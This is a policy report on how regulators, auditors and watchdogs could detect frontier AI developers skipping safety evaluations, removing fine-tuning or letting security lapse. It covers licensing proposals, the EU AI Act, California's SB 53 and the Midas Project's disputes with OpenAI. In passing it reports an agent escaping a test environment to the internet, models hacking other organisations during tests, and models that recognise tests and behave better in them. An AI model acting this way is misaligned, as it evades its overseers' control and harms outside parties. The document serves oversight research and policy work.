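# Why regulators may find it hard to tell whether frontier AI developers are cutting safety and security measures

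## What a licence would require and how a developer could fall short of it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Training one takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies do it. Some legislators, researchers and AI executives want governments to require these companies to hold a licence, because a sufficiently capable model could help people build weapons or could escape its developer's control.

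Scholars call this kind of licensing "approval regulation". A firm may not train or release a product until a regulator has approved it based on evidence that it is safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft types this way, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses frontier AI models, so any account of how such a licence would work has to draw on proposals, the lighter laws that exist and older industries.

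After the regulator grants a licence, the developer must keep certain safety and security measures in place. It might fail to do so by skipping a test to save time, or by letting a security control lapse because nobody maintains it any more. Neglect here means omitting, weakening or withdrawing a required measure, whether deliberately or by mistake.

### How a licensing regime would work

In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador (2024) designed such a regime in detail, basing its structure mostly on the FAA's approval of aircraft. His imagined regulator, the Federal AI Administration, oversees every model that developers plan to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). He bases the threshold on computing power because a developer can estimate it before work begins and a regulator can measure it. Projects above the threshold go through five phases, from first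 ideas to the period after release. Up to release, a developer needs the regulator's approval to move from each phase to the next.

The first major approval, the Training Authorization, permits a developer to begin a large training run. To get it, the developer must describe the model and its data, set out a training timeline and show that its data centres are secure. It must also list the safety measures it will use during training and forecast how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The required strictness of these measures depends on the forecasts. The developer risks a forced pause if it forecasts too low, but pays for protection it does not need if it forecasts too high.

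Training lasts for months, and the developer evaluates the model at many checkpoints. Salvador suggests running small tests very often, medium-sized ones often and the full set on a regular schedule. If the results fall outside the forecast's tolerance, the developer has to revise the forecast and perhaps tighten security. In extreme cases the regulator can stop the run, for instance if a model a third of the way through training already matches the best existing ones and looks likely to improve much further. Inspectors check from time to time that the promised measures are in use.

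Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer agree on what requirements the model must meet before release and which experiments will show that it meets them. The FAA's requirements are very exact. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must have enough power for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wants AI requirements to be as quantitative as possible, but he accepts that early ones may have to rely on general principles. Neglect is harder to establish under general principles than under a measurable requirement, because two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a developer still monitors its users well enough.

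After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator watches some of them, repeats a sample (which it may keep secret from the developer) and can add tests of its own. It has white-box access, meaning it can inspect the model's weights and internals rather than only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access). If the regulator is satisfied with the results, it issues a model deployment card, which states the conditions under which the developer may use the model. Every other use is illegal. The card can also require shutdown procedures, outside monitoring and security at the sites that house the model. A second document sets out the duties that continue after release: repeated capability tests, incident reports, and inspections whose frequency depends on the risk. The regulator can suspend or revoke the approval, or fine the developer.

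Salvador expects developers to keep training approved models against newly discovered threats after release, and he would have them notify the regulator without pausing the service. A regulator that notices a change in a model therefore still has to find out whether the developer repaired a protection or removed one.

### The required measures and the traces they leave

How easily a regulator could catch neglect depends a good deal on which measure the developer dropped.

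A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon. Skipping the test leaves no trace in the model or its outputs, only in company records, as a missing report or unused computing time. An inspector can run the test later only if the developer saved the checkpoint. The result would show what the model could do at that stage, but not whether anybody at the company knew it then. A half-hearted test is even harder to detect, because it leaves a record that looks complete. Evaluators have to draw out a model's full abilities with good prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, and an inspector may not be able to tell from a log entry how hard they tried.

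Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It changes the model's weights, and removing it changes them again. A regulator that kept a copy or digital fingerprint of the approved weights could check the current weights against it. Outsiders might also notice, because the model would start answering requests it used to refuse. A partial weakening would be less obvious.

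Filters are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns, so a developer can switch one off without changing the model's weights. The developer's configuration records should show the change. The outputs will show it only sometimes, because the model may still refuse most of the requests that the filter used to block. To detect the change from outputs, a tester has to find a request that the filter should have stopped but the model answers.

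In usage monitoring, staff and software check users' activity for signs of misuse and close accounts that raise concern. If monitoring lapses, the model's answers stay the same. A tester could open an account, act like a criminal and see whether the account is closed, but one missed case proves little because effective monitoring also misses cases. The better evidence is inside the company, such as unreviewed alerts or a disbanded monitoring team.

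The last measure protects the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They are stored in what amounts to a single file, and anyone who copies it has the model without the cost of training it. Developers therefore restrict who can reach the file and secure the computers and buildings around it. If those controls lapse, neither the model nor its outputs change. Company records may show which controls were active and who had access, but if the record-keeping lapsed too, there may be no trace. Even a theft would not prove that the developer had broken its commitments, because research at RAND, which Salvador cites, found that large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced attackers, such as states.

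Accidental and deliberate lapses also look alike from outside. A system's outputs are the same whether its filter failed to restart after a software update or a manager ordered it turned off. To tell which happened, an investigator needs records of who changed what, or accounts from people who were there.

### Whether the regulator would notice

Salvador sees a motive for neglect both before and after release. Frequent evaluation during training costs money, so a firm may decide to evaluate only at major checkpoints. After release, a firm may remove its model's safety fine-tuning if it finds that the model would perform and sell better without it. By the reasoning above, evaluating less often leaves a trace only in records, while removing the fine-tuning leaves one in the model and in what it writes.

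He argues first that a regulator could detect such conduct through random or routine audits and inspections. He borrows these from his plan for catching secret training runs, and I think they carry over better in some respects than in others.

His first reason for expecting detection is that the regulator could carry out random or routine audits and inspections. He takes these from his plan for catching secret training runs, which are easier to spot than skipped evaluations because a secret frontier run needs one of a few large data centres and a lot of money. A skipped evaluation is a small omission within a run that the regulator has already approved. To find it, an inspector has to know that the evaluation was due and ask for proof that it was done.

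He then says that if a firm strips safety fine-tuning from a model, especially one that the public can use, observers may detect the change in the model's behaviour, either informally or with statistics. He qualifies this in a footnote, because a model's outputs are partly random and researchers already find it hard to tell whether a model wrote a given text, let alone which model. The method also detects only changes to the model, so a chatbot's answers can't show whether its developer ran the tests that were due in the third month of training.

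Salvador also argues that certification could deter thieves. Because the public would know that certification requires strong security, thieves might not attempt a costly operation that they expect to fail, even if the firm had rolled back some of its measures. This deterrence would reduce the harm from lax security without correcting it or helping the regulator detect it. It would also make detection less likely in one respect, since an investigation after an attempted theft might have found the lax security. Deterring thieves has no bearing on skipped evaluations or missing fine-tuning.

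Finally, an investigation of a safety or security incident may reveal neglect and lead to fines or closer scrutiny of the firm's later applications, but only after the incident has happened.

Salvador raises one doubt against these reasons for optimism. As developers add more elaborate security and more safety techniques, checking that each one works may become difficult. He concludes that neglect is a "blurry" challenge. He calls a challenge shallow if it is no serious barrier to licensing and deep if it needs significant further work. A blurry challenge could turn out to be either, so the label does not mean moderate difficulty. He had little evidence to draw on in 2024, since his reasons for optimism include no estimate of how often an inspection or a statistical test would succeed.

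Complete removal of safety fine-tuning from a public model looks fairly easy to detect. Skipped evaluations and lapsed security look much harder to detect, because the evidence is in records that the developer itself writes and keeps.

Salvador distinguishes neglect from three other ways of breaking the rules. The first is unsanctioned development, which means training above the computing threshold without telling the regulator, and he rates it shallow. The second is faking test results, which he rates blurry, citing Volkswagen and Boeing as precedents. The third is unsanctioned deployment, which he rates deep. It includes secret use inside the company and model substitution, which means serving users a different model from the approved one. In a pure case of neglect, the regulator has authorised the training run and approved the model, and every report it received may be true, but the developer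 has left out a required safety or security measure.

Real cases would not always fit a single category. A developer that skips an evaluation and then reports a result has committed fraud. One that strips out safety fine-tuning is serving a derivative of the approved model. Salvador's description of model substitution also covers this, so his second example of neglect falls partly into the category he considers deep. The distinction between fraud and neglect is still useful in practice, because a regulator can prove fraud by comparing a false statement with the facts, whereas a developer can neglect a measure without stating anything.

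### Doubts about licensing frontier AI at all

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether the conditions that let the FDA license drugs also hold for frontier AI. In the drug industry, the regulated product is an identifiable molecule, the regulator generally knows the firms, and clinical trials are hard to hide because hospitals, funders and statisticians take part in them.

Carpenter and Ezell's first doubt is whether a regulator can clearly define the product it approves. Developers and their customers can fine-tune a model or build it into new software, and either step can change the risk, so the regulator struggles to define what needs a new approval. Neglect is also harder to identify, because a regulator that cannot say where the approved product ends cannot easily say when a developer has departed from it. Carpenter and Ezell sketch a scenario in which a regulator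 that was fully informed about the original model never sees the modified one. Responsibility can also be split among several companies, since those that build services on another firm's model may run their own monitoring and safeguards, often with less expertise and less access to information about the model.

A second doubt is whether regulators can measure the risk. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and have statistics on how often drugs cause it. There is no comparable data on catastrophic harm from AI. Testers look mainly for dangers that people have already imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

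Of the doubts about licensing, the one most relevant to neglected safety measures is whether a regulator could oversee developers after approval. Even the FDA has trouble getting firms to do what they promised once their drugs are approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, firms had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies (31%) and had submitted another 8 for review. Outsiders could count the missing studies because each was separate and named, but they would have no such list for checking whether a developer had kept a filter working. Close supervision can also require many staff. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Frontier developers face nothing like that, and they may not document their internal tests in detail. If they don't, the only records that would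 have revealed a skipped evaluation won't exist.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt whether a regulator could control small or foreign developers, though that worry concerns unlicensed training more than neglect. They do not conclude that licensing is impossible, because they argue that regulators learn. The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave the government no veto over medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, alongside advances in statistics and clinical trials. AI regulators could learn in the same way from lighter rules on registration and reporting before they get a veto. Salvador's design also helps answer the objections, since few firms can afford to train frontier models and a regulator could therefore examine each one closely and build up a private stock of tests.

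The reply is more convincing about testing than about neglect. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from, which leaves little room for learning by experience. Learning also requires somebody to notice the failures. Nobody could overlook the more than 100 deaths from a single poisonous medicine that preceded the drug law of 1938, but a regulator learns nothing from a skipped evaluation that leads to no accident.

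### The law at the end of 2026

Existing laws impose several of the same duties without a licence.

| Law or code | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep technical documentation; report serious incidents; maintain adequate cybersecurity |
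| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it, as a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act | Write and follow a safety and security framework; send the EU's AI Office a report on each model; use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
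| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |

None of these requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A developer can still neglect the duties they create, and a regulator would face the same lack of traces, but it could not respond by withdrawing a licence.

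Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 would go further. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders support. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what counts as advanced. Laboratories would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure to the department, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Developers could no longer refuse an inspection, but inspectors would still have to work out which test or control was missing.

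Representative Pramila Jayapal released the other proposal, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Executives would also have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This requirement addresses silent neglect quite directly, because an executive who knew that a measure had lapsed would have to disclose it or sign a false statement. It would do less about lapses that no executive had noticed. In late November the proposal was still a framework that Jayapal had not introduced as a bill.

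Other proposals would not require a licence. Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, would require regular reviews by outside evaluators. Under that bill, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of extreme harm (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

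The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems after certain incidents (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. But that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A regime like Salvador's, which starts before training, would have covered the model.

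None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain under divided government. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster than Congress.

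## Checking a developer's documents against its commitments

Frontier developers publish much about their safety work, partly because the law requires it. The cheapest way for a regulator to look for neglect is to compare what a developer promised with what it reports having done. This takes a few people who know the vocabulary, and they don't need access to the model. Outsiders can also do it. In 2026 the Midas Project, a small American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used this method to accuse OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of breaking California law.

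### How the comparison works

The regulator first collects the developer's commitments. Under a licence like the one Salvador proposes, they would be in the Training Authorization and the model deployment card. Under today's laws, the regulator has to rely mainly on the safety framework that each developer writes for itself. Developers revise these frameworks, so the regulator has to find the version that was in force when the developer acted. It then breaks the text into separate commitments, each with a trigger and an action. For example, a developer might commit to adding a certain protection before releasing a model if the model becomes good enough at hacking.

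Next the regulator gathers the developer's account of what it did. Developers usually publish part of this account when they release a major model, in a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The regulator has to ask for the rest, such as internal test reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

The regulator then checks the developer's documents for an entry that matches each commitment. If a developer promised to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons at five checkpoints, but its reports describe only four tests, it may have skipped the fifth or run it and left it out of the reports. The regulator can ask which happened, but it may need a legal power to demand an answer.

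### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could engage with developers only informally until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that took effect on that date, each stronger than the one before.

The Commission's mildest power under the AI Act is to demand information. It can ask for the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which carries the Act's current text, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider stays fully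 responsible for what they send.

The penalty for incomplete answers is especially useful against neglect, but only if the Commission asks the right question. If it asks for a dated list of every dangerous-capability evaluation of a model, for example, a developer that skipped a test has to reveal the gap or risk a fine for its answer.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if the answers were sufficient. The European Commission's *Article 92* text says the Office can appoint independent experts and demand technical access to the model, including source code. *Section 5*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists Article 93 as the "Power to Request Measures". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups describe enforcement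 escalating from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a false answer, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction, and under it the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

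*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of these providers in the EU. He infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have checked whether the rules for general-purpose models apply to them, written the necessary documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk, the class that includes frontier models, received extra questions about their additional duties.

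On this account, the first-round questions were largely about whether providers had done their paperwork. Those questions would expose a company that had prepared nothing, but a developer with complete paperwork could answer them well even if some of the measures it described had lapsed.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic more pointed questions. In July, both companies privately told it about incidents in which their models hacked other organisations during tests. The Financial Express quoted an official who said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". By late November, according to Uuk, who cites an article by Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur, it had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in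 response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions suggest that the voluntary briefings left gaps, but they are not a finding that either company broke the law. The Commission does not seem to have announced such a finding, or a fine, by early December 2026. The answers may still be useful, because if a company writes that it has tightened a control, the Commission can hold it to that statement in the next round.

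### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The United States has no federal law like Article 91 for frontier AI, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general consumer protection powers. In mid-October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The agency also plans to send demands to other organisations.

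An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations but would not comment further. Federal law bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A company may deceive its customers if it advertises a protection that it doesn't provide, even if no law required that protection. A practice may be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has not said publicly whether it suspects deception, unfairness or both.

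Comparing a developer's documents with its commitments is useful for a deception case, since the FTC would need a public promise and evidence that the company broke it. Such a case would be easier to make for some kinds of neglect than for others. Customers might well rely on a company's claim that it keeps conversations private, but few choose a chatbot because its developer promised to test it halfway through training. A developer that promised nothing about such tests would not have deceived anyone by skipping them.

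The demands to other organisations could be the most valuable, because a cloud company or an outside tester keeps records that the developer did not write. The FTC could check the developer's account against them. As in Europe, no outcome seems to have become public by early December.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53 if a large developer doesn't follow its own safety framework. But OpenAI's July incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Frameworks and system cards are public, so anyone can still compare them.

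The Midas Project made such a check in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and lists the safeguards each level requires. The safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include protections against misalignment, which must be in place before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving the people who oversee it.

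OpenAI announced that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project alleged the company did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards. It wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53.

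Both readings have some support in the text. OpenAI set out its rules in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the safeguards column, the misalignment requirement has no condition about autonomy, and it appears beside requirements on security and misuse that nobody disputes are triggered by High capability alone. The wording therefore favours the Midas Project's stricter reading. The rule's apparent purpose fits the narrower reading better, because the passage in the risk column that best explains the need for misalignment safeguards is about models that could get around OpenAI's own controls, and it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

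Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier outside commentary on the 2025 text, is less definite, listing misalignment safeguards as "probably" among the consequences of High cyber capability.

Even if a regulator accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence in its system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from about 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, run by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project argued that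 OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

If the regulator preferred the stricter reading, OpenAI would probably have been in breach unless it had safeguards that it did not describe. OpenAI had been monitoring how its staff used the model, but it reviewed the activity only afterwards. It wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

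So the same facts could mean a clear violation or no violation at all. Demanding internal documents might reveal which safeguards OpenAI had, or how its staff understood the rule before the dispute began, but a court or regulator would still have to decide what the rule meant.

California has not publicly done so. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

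### The missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its safety framework under SB 53. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes being unable to direct or shut down a model reliably. For all of these except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing capability.

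The Midas Project then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's system cards and found none. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Forlini that its approach was still based on the older Preparedness Framework and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. On its website, OpenAI says the new framework applies "relevant parts" of its approach to specific legal obligations. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework and published the results.

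OpenAI's wording gives it a lot of discretion. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it called the tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", which falls short of promising to publish a tier for every model.

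Other passages are firmer. The company wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also wrote that it records its assessment results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish with each new model. A reader could therefore reasonably expect to find the results in that report.

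For cyberattacks, the missing tier matters little. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the older framework and defines that level in almost the same words as tier 3 of the newer one, so anyone who reads both documents can work out the tier.

An assessment of loss-of-control risk is harder to reconstruct. As the Midas Project pointed out, the older framework has no specific assessment of this risk, although it covers self-improvement and treats long-range autonomy as a subject for research. A regulator could not tell from the public documents whether OpenAI assessed the risk without publishing the result, which would at most breach a duty to publish, or never assessed it, which would mean it neglected a safety measure.

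A power to demand documents would help more here than in the February dispute, because a regulator could ask for the assessment and see whether it exists. The European Commission has that power, and the same framework serves as OpenAI's public summary of its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. California had apparently not announced any action on the September complaint by early December.

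### When developers write their own rules

In both disputes, OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar because a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague plans, since a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test by a particular date.

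Vague wording can have honest causes as well. OpenAI had no reliable measure of long-range autonomy, so a precise threshold might have been arbitrary. Researchers are still working out how to measure loss of control. If regulators forced companies to be exact too early, they might commit to tests that measure the wrong thing.

Under a licence, the regulator would agree the conditions before the developer acted, which should remove some of this ambiguity. It could ask the developer to specify what would trigger each safeguard and what evidence would show it was in place. The February dispute might not have arisen if somebody had asked OpenAI in 2025 whether High cyber capability alone required misalignment safeguards. A regulator could also interpret unclear commitments against the company that drafted them, as courts often do with contracts. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly,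 though some might respond by promising less.

Even so, no regulator will foresee every question, particularly about abilities that models don't yet have. Some cases would still turn on judgement.

### What documents cannot show

Even when a commitment is clear and the developer's report matches it, the regulator has only the developer's word that the measure was running.

In its May framework, for example, OpenAI wrote that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. In July, one of its agents escaped a test environment through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. In a letter from several states to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" environment was in fact so. Someone checking the documents in June would have found a description of a suitable control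 but no sign of the vulnerability.

A report can also be accurate when the developer writes it but soon become outdated. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI hired testers to attack a program that screens requests and answers about hacking. They tested it with earlier models, and OpenAI changed the program's configuration several times during the tests. The company disclosed all this and expected the newer model to make little difference to the results. But the testers attacked a slightly different system from the one customers used on release day, and their results can't show whether the program still worked six months later.

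Updates don't fully solve this. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A broken filter changes what users can get from the system but not the model's capabilities. If nobody at the company notices the fault, OpenAI could follow both rules and still leave an inaccurate report in place without anyone having lied.

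A regulator can get somewhat better evidence by asking for records that staff and software created during day-to-day work. For example, it could pick a week at random and demand every alert from the developer's monitoring system, with notes on who reviewed each one. A developer whose monitoring had lapsed would then have to admit it, claim to have lost the records or forge them. Forging records is riskier than writing an optimistic paragraph in a system card, because several employees might know about the forgery and other records might contradict it. Still, a regulator that sees only the copies the developer sends cannot easily tell whether they are complete.

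The groups behind the open letter that Uuk summarises similarly complain that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

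## Audits and evaluators inside the company

An auditor who works inside a developer's offices can inspect the systems that the developer's documents describe. She can check whether a filter is running, count unreviewed alerts, or ask an engineer what happened to a scheduled test. Until 2026, hardly any outsiders had done this at a frontier AI company. Outside evaluators usually tested a model remotely, shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported such tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether the developer ran its own tests during training or who can copy the weights.

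*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller check, in which independent experts with access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards. No developer seems to have gone through an audit this broad yet, but the proposal is detailed enough to show how one would work.

### An audit from start to finish

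The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope of the audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how its managers make decisions, because a model can do harm inside the company even if nobody outside uses it. The auditor will probably miss anything outside the scope. For example, an auditor brought in to test the monitoring of AI agents has no reason to ask who can enter the server room. A regulator looking for neglect would do best to start with a list of the required measures and their due dates.

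Brundage and colleagues say the auditor also needs access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. The computing records are especially useful for detecting skipped evaluations. Evaluations take computing time, so an auditor can check whether any machines were running a reported test on the day it supposedly took place. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators need access to the model's internals (white-box access) because some models can recognise a test and behave more safely during it.

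The auditor can then repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations on the saved checkpoints. This is the main way to catch a half-hearted test, because the records of such a test can be complete. Suppose a developer had to run 40 evaluations and ran four of them half-heartedly. An auditor who reruns ten at random has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of those four. If only one was half-hearted, the chance falls to 25%. These figures optimistically assume that a rerun always exposes a half-hearted test. If the auditor gets a higher score than the developer reported, the cause may be chance, or prompting techniques that nobody knew when the developer ran the test. The auditor should therefore repeat the test several times and try it with the techniques known when the developer ran it.

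Interviews give auditors information that the records lack. An auditor can ask an engineer why a test took two hours in June and ten minutes in July, then ask the engineer's manager the same question separately. Interviewees may also mention problems that the auditor did not know to look for.

The auditor then drafts her findings. Brundage and colleagues would give the company a formal chance to correct factual errors without letting it unduly influence the conclusions. An apparently missing test may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of name or a better test that replaced it. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, the auditor can report which measure was missing, for how long, and whether anybody knew.

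The public might get only a summary or a redacted version of the final report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full text. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They want each report to state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

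### Four levels of assurance

A clean audit is less trustworthy the more the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by this reliance, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more confidential material, checks more of the company's statements and examines more of the company.

AAL-1 was the best industry practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked in roughly this way when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It ran its own tests and also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test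 results were not misleading, although those answers came from the company under review.

Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the whole organisation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan in the same direction. METR would assess the risk that each company loses control of its AI, rather than the risk from a single model, though at first it would still draw partly on information it requested from the companies.

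Auditors would take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out any deception by the company that was large enough to matter. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged both levels technically and organisationally infeasible and called for research and pilot audits to change that.

AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels that auditors can reach, are better suited to finding honest lapses than concealed ones. If a filter failed to restart and nobody noticed, the staff have no reason to hide its settings, and the auditor may come across the fault. But a manager who cancelled an evaluation and wants nobody to know may be able to influence which records the auditor sees, so a clean result at either level is weak evidence against deliberate neglect.

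The upper assurance levels still looked out of reach at the start of December 2026. Evaluators had gained much deeper access at Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought their work closer to AAL-2, but none appears to claim that it could rule out deception. An auditor could rule it out only if she knew that there were no systems or records beyond those she had seen, and both companies still withhold some material.

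### The first evaluators inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies a new, deeper kind of review called an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, and they usually work in its offices.

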